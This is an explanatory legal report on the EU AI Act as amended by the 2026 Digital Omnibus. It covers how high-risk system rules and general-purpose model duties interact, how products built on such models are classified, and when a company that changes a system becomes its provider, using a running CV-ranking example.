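# High-Risk Rules and Value-Chain Duties under the EU AI Act for Systems Built on General-Purpose Models

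## How does the AI Act divide its rules between systems and models?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. As a regulation, it binds companies in every member state directly. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reworked the proposal, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Parliament and the Council later amended it through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which has been in force since 27 July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up edition, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the amended wording article by article.

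The Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a note that the Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026. A system is a working piece of software, such as a program that ranks job applications, and a model is the trained component inside it. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by level of risk, and the Council and the Parliament later added a separate chapter on general-purpose models. These include OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and the models of the French company Mistral.

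### A product-safety law

The rules for systems follow the New Legislative Framework, a template that EU law already used for toys, medical devices and many other goods. Before the first sale, the manufacturer checks the product against the legal requirements, signs a declaration that it meets them and puts the CE mark on it. The authorities then know who is responsible if the product later turns out to break the rules.

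The AI Act applies this template to software, with the provider in the manufacturer's position. Before a high-risk system reaches the market, the provider carries out a conformity assessment (the check against the Act's requirements). It then draws up an EU declaration of conformity and keeps it available to the authorities for ten years. By drawing up the declaration, the provider assumes responsibility for compliance under Article 47(4). Providers carry out most of these assessments themselves. Among the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, can currently require an outside assessment body.

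Recital 79 in the Council of the European Union's text of the original Act (the recitals are the numbered explanations before the articles) makes one specific person or company, the provider, responsible for a system, whether or not that provider designed or developed it. This is important when one company trains a model, a second builds a tool on it and a third uses the tool.

Product-safety law also depends on what a product is for. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it against metrics and thresholds that suit its intended purpose. A provider can do that for a program that ranks job applicants, but it is much harder for a model that can also write code and summarise medical notes, and whose developer may never learn which of these uses its customers intend. The Act's separate chapter on models covers developers in that position.

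### The terms

Article 3 of the Act defines an *AI system* as a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, text, recommendations or decisions. The system may or may not keep adapting after release.

A *general-purpose AI model* is a model that "displays significant generality", performs many different tasks competently and can be built into a variety of downstream systems. Under Recital 97, a model becomes a system only when a developer adds further components, such as a user interface. If the resulting system can still serve many purposes, it is a *general-purpose AI system*. In a chat assistant, for example, the model generates the answers, and the system is the model together with the chat window, user accounts, standing instructions and any other components the company has added.

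The *provider* is whoever develops a system or a model, or has it developed, and then places it on the market, or puts the system into service, under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges money. The *deployer* is whoever uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. An employer that buys a ranking tool and runs it on its applicants is therefore a deployer, and the company whose name is on the tool is its provider. A *downstream provider* is a provider whose system integrates an AI model, whether its own or another company's.

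Two events bring a product under the rules. *Placing on the market* is the first time anyone supplies a system or a model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of business. *Putting into service* applies only to systems and means supplying one for first use directly to a deployer, or for the supplier's own use in the EU. A system that a company builds for itself and never sells can therefore still come under the Act. For models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for model providers, "placing on the market" covers downloads, cloud services, programming interfaces and models that reach the market inside an application. It can also cover a model that a company uses only internally, if the process is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

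A system's *intended purpose* is the use for which the provider intends it, including the context and conditions of use, as shown by the provider's instructions, sales and promotional material, statements and technical documentation. The definition does not depend on what the software could do if others used it differently. The two sets of rules differ most on this point, because a model's legal class does depend on what the model could do.

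Article 2 of the AI Act exempts systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

### Chapter III: high-risk systems

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sorts systems into four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, and the second covers high-risk systems. Systems in the third level have only transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. The great majority of systems are in the lowest level, minimal or no risk.

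A system can become high-risk under Chapter III in two ways. The first is to be a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, where that product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The second is to have one of the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. The Commission's examples of high-risk uses include software that sorts CVs for recruitment.

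The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks for as long as the system is in use, control the quality of the data behind it and write technical documentation that lets an authority check compliance. The system must keep logs automatically, come with instructions that deployers can understand, allow people to oversee it and perform with appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must keep monitoring the system after it goes on the market. These duties concern the system, and they fall on its provider even where most of the relevant behaviour comes from a model that another company trained.

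### Chapter V: general-purpose models

Chapter V applies to the provider of a general-purpose model, whatever anyone later builds with it. Under Article 53 that provider must:

- keep technical documentation on the model, including its training and testing, and give it to the authorities on request;
- supply information to companies that want to integrate the model into their systems;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
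- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

A provider from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places the model on the market. The two documentation duties and the duty to appoint a representative do not apply if the provider releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), architecture and usage information. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required.

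The Act gives no number for "significant generality", but Commission guidelines offer a working test. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission explains that this amount of computation is typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large training set. The test is only indicative, so a narrow model may fall outside the class even if it exceeds the threshold, and a versatile model may fall inside even if it doesn't. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

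Heavier duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model meets the legal criterion if it has *high-impact capabilities*, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure directly, a model is presumed under Article 51 to meet this criterion if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. This is a hundred times the Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model. The Digital Omnibus did not change the 10^25 figure.

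The drafters had a practical reason to choose computation. Developers must plan large training runs and reserve computing power well in advance, so they know before a run ends whether it will cross the threshold. Recital 112 relies on this, and Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Still, recital 111 describes computation as only one of the relevant approximations of capability, and the Act allows exceptions on both sides of the threshold. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, for example because the most advanced models have surpassed it. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and can change the threshold itself as hardware and algorithms improve.

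The provider of a systemic-risk model must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to trigger unwanted behaviour), and must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. The provider must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. An open-source licence brings no exemption for systemic-risk models.

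### One product under both chapters

Both chapters can apply to the same provider. If a laboratory trains a large general-purpose model and then sells its own recruitment tool based on it, Recital 97 treats the model as placed on the market along with the tool, so the laboratory has the duties for models as well as those for systems. Under Recital 114, the extra duties for models with systemic risk apply whether the provider supplies the model alone or embeds it in a system or a product.

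If a laboratory develops the model and another company puts its name on the recruitment tool, the laboratory must meet the obligations in Chapter V for the model, and the other company must meet those in Chapter III for the tool.

Either chapter can also apply without the other. A small program trained only to score CVs can be a high-risk system even though it contains no general-purpose model. A spam filter that runs on one of the most capable models is not high-risk, but the model's developer must still meet every Chapter V duty. A model's capability therefore does not determine whether a product that uses it is high-risk.

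### The dates

The Act's rules take effect in stages, and the Digital Omnibus moved some of them.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement against model providers; transparency duties and most other remaining rules |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibition on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
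| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I systems (originally 2 August 2027) |

At the end of 2026, the chapter on models is in operation, but the high-risk duties are not. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. A company that sells a CV-ranking tool has another year before the Annex III duties begin.

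The legislators postponed the high-risk dates because the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed in order to comply were not yet in place. Recital 40 of the Omnibus gives both reasons, and the record confirms them. A harmonised standard turns a broad legal requirement, such as appropriate accuracy, into technical steps, and a provider that follows it is legally presumed to comply. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to produce such standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, when the rest were still in development, according to the European Parliament's note.

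Member states were also slow. Each had to name a single contact point for market surveillance (the checking of products already on sale) by 2 August 2025. By March 2026, five months before the Annex III duties were originally due to start, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission they had done so, according to a Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai.

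Cooley's summary of the Omnibus gives the postponement as sixteen months for Annex III and twelve for Annex I. The new dates are fixed, so the Annex III duties will begin on 2 December 2027 even if standards are still missing.

Under the amended Article 111, the Act's rules apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This test applies to the type of system rather than to each copy, so a provider that lawfully supplied one unit before that date can keep supplying the same type and model unchanged. Providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

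### A running example

The example here is a tool that ranks job applicants. An employer uploads a job description and several hundred CVs, and the tool uses a general-purpose model to read the CVs and score each applicant. It gives a short written reason for each score and lists the applicants in order. A recruiter usually reads only the top of the list. In every version of the example below, employers in the EU first use the tool in 2028, after the Annex III duties have begun. The versions differ in who made the model and the tool, and where.

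**Version 1** uses a programming interface. A Dutch firm builds the tool on a US laboratory's model and sells the tool to employers under its own brand. The firm has no copy of the model. Its software sends each CV through the interface to the laboratory's servers and receives the model's answer. The firm writes the scoring instructions and builds the database and the screens that recruiters see.

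**Version 2: the configured assistant.** An employer in the EU subscribes to a chat assistant that a US laboratory offers for general office work. A member of the employer's personnel department writes standing instructions that tell the assistant how to score applicants, uploads the company's hiring criteria and shares the configured assistant with colleagues, who use it for every vacancy. In this version, nobody sells a ranking tool.

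In version 3, a US software company builds the tool and sells it online, under its own name, to employers in several EU countries. The company has no office, staff or servers in the EU.

In version 4, the Dutch firm from version 1 builds the same product on a different, open-weight model. A Chinese company has published the model's weights for anyone to download. The firm runs a copy on its own servers, has no contract with the Chinese company and sends it no data.

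## When is a system built on a general-purpose model high-risk?

A company that builds a product on a general-purpose model can classify it by answering five questions in order. Is the product an AI system? What is its intended purpose? Does that purpose include a use listed in Annex III? If so, does one of the exceptions in Article 6(3) apply? Does the system profile people? If it does, none of the exceptions applies.

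The fullest guidance on these questions is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The guidelines were due on 2 February 2026, but the Commission took extra time to incorporate stakeholders' comments and released the draft on 19 May, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026). A consultation on the draft ran until 23 July. Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, but no final version seems to have appeared by early December. The guidelines will not be binding, though the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that national authorities are likely to follow them.

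### The system and its purpose

There is rarely any doubt that a product built on a general-purpose model is an AI system, because software that sends text to a language model and uses the answer infers outputs from inputs, as Article 3 requires. A model alone is not a system, so a laboratory that supplies only a model has nothing to classify under Article 6. It is harder to tell whether older software is an AI system. DLA Piper reports that financial firms still struggle to work out which of their existing tools are AI systems and where one system ends and the next begins.

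The provider must decide a system's intended purpose before the system reaches the market, and that purpose determines its risk class even if nobody has used it yet. A system with many intended uses is high-risk if one of them is a listed use. For credit scoring, the European Commission says that a provider whose system has several purposes needs to assess compliance only for the high-risk one.

In versions 1, 3 and 4 of the running example, the purpose is clear because the provider sells the product as a tool for ranking job applicants. The classification doesn't depend on whether the underlying model is American or Chinese, or on whether the provider rents access to it or runs a copy. The configured assistant in version 2 is much harder to classify.

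### The uses listed in Annex III

Annex III names eight areas and sets out a closed list of uses in each, so operating in one of these areas does not by itself make a system high-risk. The table shows the uses most likely for a product built on a language model.

| Area | Listed uses most relevant to language models |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Recognising emotions from a voice or face |
| Critical infrastructure | Acting as a safety component in digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity |
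| Education and vocational training | Deciding on admission; marking work that counts towards a grade; choosing a student's level; detecting cheating in tests |
| Employment | Targeting job advertisements; filtering applications; evaluating candidates; deciding on promotion or dismissal; monitoring performance |
| Essential services | Deciding eligibility for public benefits; assessing people's credit; pricing life and health insurance; sorting emergency calls |
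| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence; assessing the risk of offending |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Helping officials examine asylum, visa or residence applications |
| Justice and democratic processes | Assisting judicial authorities; influencing the outcome of elections |

The high-risk list's exact wording can exclude products that resemble those it covers. Emotion recognition counts only if it uses biometric data. A program that infers emotions from how a person types is therefore on the list, but one that infers an article's tone from its text is not. In education, the European Commission distinguishes marking that counts towards a final grade from feedback that only helps a student learn. A tutoring program that adjusts the difficulty of its exercises is therefore outside the list, unless teachers also use its reports to set grades.

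Whether a system is high-risk also depends on whom it serves. An employer's tool that compares CVs with a vacancy is high-risk, but a tool that makes the same comparison for an applicant and suggests changes to the CV is not, because the applicant controls it and uses it outside the recruitment process. This holds even if both tools run on the same model and produce nearly the same analysis.

The Commission can add, amend or remove uses in Annex III by delegated act (a legal instrument that changes specified parts of a law without a new legislative procedure). It must review the list every year. A system whose use is not on the list cannot be high-risk under Annex III, however serious its risks, until the Commission adds that use.

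The Annex I route covers regulated products and their safety components, and systems that are high-risk under it cannot use the exceptions in Article 6(3). In the Digital Omnibus, the European Union redefined a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. A feature that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience has no safety function. A chatbot that explains a medical device's manual therefore normally falls outside this route, but software that is itself a medical device may fall within it. The EU also removed machinery from the Act's direct high-risk requirements. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to EU machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

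### The four exceptions

A system with a listed use is not high-risk if it meets any one of four conditions. The legislators reasoned that such a system does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The European Commission wants providers to read the conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It does not ask for a separate assessment of how much risk remains.

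A **narrow procedural task** changes the form or order of information without evaluating it. Examples include sorting university applications by course level, converting scanned visa files into text, and flagging incomplete forms. Scoring or ranking documents does not qualify, nor does labelling them "useful" or "less useful".

**Improving a completed human activity** means refining a result that a person has already reached. For example, a manager might decide on a promotion, write the reasons and assign the rating, then use a writing assistant to polish the language. If the assistant proposes a substantially different result, the exception no longer applies.

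The exception for **detecting decision-making patterns** covers a program that compares a teacher's marks with that teacher's earlier ones and flags anomalies. The program can prompt someone to reopen a finished assessment, but only a person who has properly reviewed the case may change the result.

**Preparatory tasks** include indexing, searching and translating files before anyone assesses them. The Commission counts outputs that give general background to a decision as preparatory, but not those that recommend or evaluate something in the individual case. In one of its examples, a chatbot answers factual questions, such as the applicant's age, for officials who decide on care or healthcare benefits. It is exempt if the official must review the information. A chatbot that answers the same officials' legal questions about the applicant's eligibility is high-risk, because their decision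 may rest on its answers.

A small change in a system's function can change its risk classification. The Commission exempts a system that turns a recruiter's chosen tasks and qualifications into a job description. If the system chooses the qualifications itself, it is high-risk, because they affect who can get the job.

One of the draft's examples fits badly with this narrow reading. An online exam supervisor suspects a student of cheating and asks an AI system to check. The system analyses the student's keystrokes and mouse movements and reports that they are consistent with cheating. The Commission exempts the system on the ground that it improves on a completed human activity. But the supervisor has so far formed only a suspicion, and the report could determine whether an investigation follows. The analysis also looks like profiling, which would rule out any exception. Other providers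 would be unwise to rely on this example.

### Profiling

A system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as work performance, finances, health, reliability or behaviour. For example, a system profiles people if it predicts from their records how well they would do a job, but not necessarily if it groups them by age or height.

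A system can be high-risk because it profiles someone other than the person the decision concerns. The European Commission gives the example of a system that looks for inconsistencies in past recruitment decisions. Such a system could normally use the exception for detecting decision-making patterns, but if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it profiles them and is high-risk.

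This rule leaves little room for exceptions among products built on language models. Most of the listed uses involve a judgement about an individual, and a system that makes or proposes such a judgement from personal data will usually be profiling. The exceptions mainly apply to products that handle documents about people without assessing them.

### The provider's own assessment

The provider decides whether an exception applies, and no authority has to approve the decision in advance. If the provider is right, neither it nor its customers have any of the Chapter III duties for high-risk systems. It must still document its assessment before the system reaches the market. According to the European Commission, the document should describe:

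- the system's intended purpose;
- why the system falls under Annex III;
- which exception applies, and why;
- why the system does not profile people.

The provider must also register the system in an EU database. In the Omnibus, the European Union kept this duty, which it called crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but deleted two of the required entries: a short summary of the provider's grounds for the exemption and a list of the member states where the system is available. The provider must still name the exception it relies on, but a customer or journalist who consults the database will not see its reasoning. National authorities can request the full assessment.

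Article 80 lets a market surveillance authority correct a wrong classification. If the authority has sufficient reason to think that an exempted system is high-risk, it evaluates the system against the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to bring the system into compliance by a set deadline. The provider must then correct the system everywhere in the EU. A provider that misses the deadline, or that misclassified the system to avoid the rules, can be fined.

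This procedure depends on what providers report. A provider that claims an exception must document the claim and register the system in a database, and an authority can check both records. A provider that concludes its product has no listed use does not have to document or register anything. A company that sells a general assistant will often be in this position. Article 80 is written for systems exempted under Article 6(3), so an authority would have to learn of the problem another way, such as from a complaint, and use its general powers.

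### Human review and linked systems

Adding a human decision-maker does not stop a system from being high-risk. The European Commission reasons that classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human review of the output does not change. Human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems, so it cannot exempt a system from those requirements.

The draft's example CV ranker is high-risk even though recruiters may review and override every ranking, because its scores are a primary input to their decision. The draft also describes a background-check tool whose users formally review each case, but when there are many applicants, an employer may exclude those marked "high risk" before anyone opens their files. The recruiter in the running example does much the same by reading only the top of the list.

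Human involvement can still help show that an exception applies. The Commission exempts a system that summarises medical reports for a benefits official only if the official also reviews the relevant information in the reports. The provider must show that the system's task is limited, and an instruction that a person must approve each decision is not enough to show this.

Similarly, the Commission treats several AI systems as one if they work together and their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. An exception that would cover one of the systems alone then no longer applies. The rule is meant to stop providers from avoiding the high-risk class by splitting a product into harmless-looking parts.

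The rule expressly covers agentic systems, which carry out linked series of actions. Suppose one agent extracts qualifications from CVs, another compares them with the vacancy, and a third invites the best matches to an interview. The first agent might be exempt if sold separately. But the three agents together select candidates, so the whole arrangement is high-risk.

A part of a system remains outside the high-risk rules if it is separable and doesn't feed into the decision. One example is a program that schedules interviews after a recruiter has chosen the candidates. The rules are harder to apply in practice when an employer connects agents from different suppliers, none of which intended its agent for recruitment. The combination may be high-risk even though no supplier sold a high-risk system, which raises the question of who counts as its provider.

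### The general-purpose assistant

The rules are hardest to apply to an assistant that a company sells for no particular task. The US laboratory in version 2 offers its assistant for general office work, but it can rank job applicants if a customer asks. Whether this makes the assistant itself high-risk depends on how one reads the term "intended purpose".

Under paragraph 12 of the draft, the European Commission looks at everything the provider publishes or agrees with customers about the system, including instructions, contracts, usage policies, advertising and technical documents. If these present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as part of the intended purpose, and the system is high-risk. This applies especially where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given the system's capabilities. Forbidding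 high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. Any limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the materials.

DLA Piper argues instead that the user decides what a multi-purpose assistant does in a given case, so the user, not the provider, defines the intended purpose. A user who chooses a high-risk use may then take on a provider's obligations under Article 25. The firm thinks the draft largely confirms this view, but also acknowledges that paragraph 12 in effect creates a presumption against broadly marketed systems. These two statements are difficult to reconcile, because the firm's view makes an employer that sets up the assistant to rank applicants responsible for compliance, while under paragraph 12 the laboratory may already have been responsible when it put the assistant on the market.

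Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use "intended by the provider", as specified in the provider's own materials. On this wording, the user cannot define the purpose. A user can change it later under Article 25, but only if the provider has already set one. DLA Piper's reading therefore describes what may happen after the sale better than how to classify the product beforehand.

The same definition supports part of paragraph 12. It lists promotional material alongside instructions, so a provider can't advertise an assistant for screening applicants and then rely on terms of service that prohibit that use. According to DLA Piper, many providers explicitly market their general-purpose products for human resources, recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions.

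Paragraph 12 is less convincing where the provider's materials do not address high-risk uses. The definition refers to a use *specified* in those materials, and "helps with office work" specifies neither recruitment nor credit scoring. The Commission fills the gap with uses that are feasible and foreseeable. Yet the Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for foreseeable uses outside the intended purpose, and the Commission itself insists on this distinction two paragraphs earlier. Nor does the Commission treat capability alone as establishing a purpose in its footnote on recruitment, where it writes that a system for evaluating business tenders is not high-risk just because it could in theory evaluate an offer from a self-employed person.

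Article 25 also indicates that the legislators expected some general-purpose systems to reach the market outside the high-risk class. It covers companies that change the purpose of a system, "including a general-purpose AI system", that was not previously high-risk. Paragraph 12 allows this only if the provider consistently excludes the listed uses.

The Commission does have a practical argument. Without the presumption, a provider could sell an assistant that is obviously useful for hiring, say nothing about hiring and leave every customer to bear the consequences. The provider has the most control over how the product is described, and it can avoid the presumption by describing the limits properly.

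Under the Act's current text, an assistant that its provider promotes for recruitment is high-risk, regardless of its terms of service. An assistant whose provider excludes recruitment and every other listed use throughout its materials is not high-risk when sold. The Commission would classify an assistant advertised only in general terms as high-risk, but Article 3(12) only weakly supports that conclusion, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

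If paragraph 12 stays in the final guidelines, providers of general assistants will have a strong reason to exclude every listed use in all their materials. Otherwise they would have to meet the high-risk requirements for hiring, exams, credit and many other uses at once. Widespread exclusions would shift responsibility towards customers who use the assistants for those purposes anyway, which is close to the result DLA Piper describes.

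### Four products

The CV-ranking tool in versions 1, 3 and 4 is high-risk. Annex III covers systems that filter job applications and evaluate candidates, and the European Commission uses an almost identical tool as an example. No exception applies, because the tool scores and profiles applicants.

**A staff assistant that summarises CVs.** Suppose an employer gives all its staff a general assistant, and personnel officers use it to summarise CVs. The draft exempts a system that organises information from CVs in a searchable database, as well as the medical-report summariser described above, but it gives no example of a CV summariser. By analogy, a tool that condenses CVs neutrally, for recruiters who still read the originals, probably qualifies for an exception. If the provider designs the summaries to show how well each applicant fits the vacancy, the tool evaluates candidates and is high-risk.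 If recruiters are meant to decide from the summaries alone, even a neutral summary may influence the result too much to qualify.

This analysis applies only if summarising CVs is part of the assistant's intended purpose. If the provider has consistently excluded recruitment, the assistant is not high-risk as sold. If the provider's materials do not mention recruitment, paragraph 12 would make the assistant high-risk. This would be so even if the personnel officers only used it to summarise CVs, because its open-ended purpose would also include ranking.

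**A tool that drafts exam questions** is probably not high-risk. The uses listed for education concern admitting students, evaluating learning outcomes, choosing a student's level and monitoring tests, and a tool that only writes questions does none of these. The closest example in the Commission's draft is a program that prepares questions for a teacher who will assess whether a student is ready for a certain level. The Commission places this program within a listed use but exempts it as preparatory. The draft's exam checker is less comparable because it corrects ambiguous wording in a teacher's finished exam, while a drafting tool creates the content.

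The provider of the drafting tool must document an assessment and register the tool in the database if the tool is exempt, but not if it is outside the list. If the provider adds a function that marks the answers and the marks count towards a grade, the product becomes high-risk.

**A credit-scoring agent.** An agent is high-risk if it collects a person's income and payment records, calculates a score and recommends whether to grant a mortgage. It profiles the applicant, so no exception applies, and dividing the work among several agents would not change the result. The classification is the same whether the company that runs the agent makes the lending decision or sells the score to a bank.

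Whether an agent falls under this use depends on what the provider intends it to assess. An agent that evaluates only companies is outside the list, even if it checks an owner who backs the company's loan. An agent whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud is also outside the list. The Commission also excludes credit it considers non-essential, such as travel loans, but the provider must be able to show that the agent is intended solely for such credit.

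### How many systems are high-risk?

The European Commission expects most AI systems in the eight areas to avoid the high-risk requirements because the list of uses is closed. The share of general-purpose assistants that avoid them will depend heavily on whether the Commission keeps paragraph 12 and on how carefully providers then describe what their products are for.

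## When does a company that changes a system or a model become its provider?

A company can become the provider of a high-risk AI system in two ways. It can develop its own system, which makes it the provider under Article 3 even if another company trained the underlying model. It can also rename, modify or give a new purpose to a system that someone else has already put on the market, in which case it replaces the initial provider under Article 25(1). General-purpose models have a separate test, based mainly on how much computation the change takes.

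### Building a system or taking one over

The Dutch firm in version 1 of the running example is a provider by the first route because it develops a ranking tool and sells it under its own brand, which is all Article 3 requires. It does not replace an earlier provider, since the tool had none. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) divide the roles between the model's developer and the system's builder in the same way.

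*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, treats a very similar case differently. In its example, a company licenses a chat-style general-purpose system, connects to it through an API and builds a tool that returns a ranked shortlist of applicants. Schnurr considers the company a provider under Article 25(1)(c) because it gave the licensed system a high-risk purpose.

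That reading works only if the interface gives access to a finished system. Clause (c) covers changes to an AI system, so it cannot apply to a firm that rents access to a model alone. If the laboratory does supply a system, both routes are arguable. On either reading, a firm that writes the scoring instructions, builds the database and the screens, and sells the result under its own name is the provider, because it has developed a system in any ordinary sense. The route still matters to the firm, because the initial provider must cooperate with it under Article 25(2) only if the firm became the provider under Article 25(1).

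The amended text, as given in the European Commission's *Article 25*, covers any distributor, importer, deployer or other third party. Such a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it:

- (a) puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service;
- (b) substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk;
- (c) changes the intended purpose of a system that was not classified as high-risk, including a general-purpose AI system, so that it becomes high-risk.

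The new provider takes on all the provider's duties, and the initial provider stops being the provider of "that specific AI system". On this wording, the initial provider remains responsible for the unmodified copies that its other customers use. It may not know which copies those are because, as Schnurr points out, the Act does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the initial provider.

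Clause (a) has an exception for contracts. A staffing agency that resells the Dutch firm's tool as its own product becomes the provider, but the two companies can agree that the Dutch firm keeps the obligations. It is unclear whether such an agreement would bind an authority acting against the agency. Clauses (b) and (c) have no such exception, so a customer that changes a tool's purpose cannot rely on its contract to leave the provider's duties with the vendor.

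Article 25(3) has a similar rule for AI systems that are safety components of products, such as medical devices, covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I. For example, a manufacturer of radiotherapy machines might buy software that stops the beam when a patient moves. If the software is high-risk and reaches the market with the machine under the manufacturer's name, the manufacturer is the software's provider. The same is true if the software goes into service under the manufacturer's name after the machine is on the market. The rule applies even if the manufacturer has not changed the software.

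### The routes in the running example

In versions 1, 3 and 4, the company that sells the ranking tool is its provider under Article 3. This is true even though the US software company in version 3 has no office in the EU and the Dutch firm in version 4 has no contract with the Chinese company that trained the model.

Version 2, the configured assistant, falls under clause (c) if the laboratory has excluded recruitment and the other listed uses throughout its materials, because the assistant was then not high-risk when sold. The employer gave it a high-risk purpose by setting it up to score applicants, and so becomes the provider. The employer is also the deployer because it uses the system itself.

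The outcome changes if the laboratory advertises the assistant for recruitment. The assistant is then already high-risk, and clause (c) covers only systems that were not. The laboratory remains the provider and the employer is a deployer, unless the employer puts its own name on the assistant or configures it in a way that counts as a substantial modification. If the laboratory's materials do not mention recruitment, the answer depends on paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification, which would treat the assistant as high-risk from the start.

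So an employer that does the same thing in all three cases may or may not be a provider, and it has to read the laboratory's sales material to find out. Even that may not settle the question, because clause (c) refers to a system that "has not been classified as high-risk", and the laboratory does the classifying. If the laboratory wrongly decides that its assistant is not high-risk, the wording can support a claim against the employer, although the laboratory made the mistake.

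Systems that are exempt under Article 6(3) can also come under clause (c). An employer might buy a program that only stores CVs in a searchable database, which the Commission would exempt, and then make it high-risk by adding a function that scores the applicants.

### Substantial modification

Clause (b) depends on the definition of "substantial modification" in Article 3(23). This is a change to a system after it reaches the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Under Article 43(4), the modified system then needs a new conformity assessment, whoever made the change. A third party that makes such a change becomes the provider.

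The idea comes from the Commission's 2022 "Blue Guide", a non-binding handbook on EU product rules. Schnurr lists the Guide's three conditions for treating a changed product as new. The change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also change the nature of the hazard or raise the level of risk, and someone must supply the changed product or put it into service. Under the Guide, companies may treat software updates that do not affect compliance as maintenance. Even after a substantial modification, a company need not repeat tests on aspects of the product that the change did not affect.

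Under the Blue Guide, a change must create a new hazard or increase risk to count as substantial, while Article 3(23) requires only that it "affects" compliance. Read literally, the Act could require a new assessment for an update that makes a hiring tool more accurate. The Blue Guide's test is more sensible, because penalising improvements would discourage vendors from making them, but only guidance or a court can confirm that it applies under the Act.

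A provider can avoid reassessment by planning changes in advance. Article 43(4) expressly allows this for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to the system and its performance do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The system must stay within the limits the provider set. For example, a hiring tool that learns from recruiters' feedback might have a documented minimum accuracy for each group of applicants.

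The provider can therefore choose how broadly to assess the tool. Covering many jobs, settings and types of data costs more at the start but leaves customers free to adapt the tool. A narrow assessment costs less, but any customer that goes beyond it risks becoming the provider.

Vendors often test a new version of a product on some of their live users to compare it with the old one, and these tests are a borderline case. The Act's exemption for testing before release does not cover tests in real-world conditions. Schnurr therefore argues that such a test of a high-risk system could be treated either as development of the new version or as use of a modified system, which could require a new assessment. Article 60 allows real-world tests of high-risk systems under conditions that include a test plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved.

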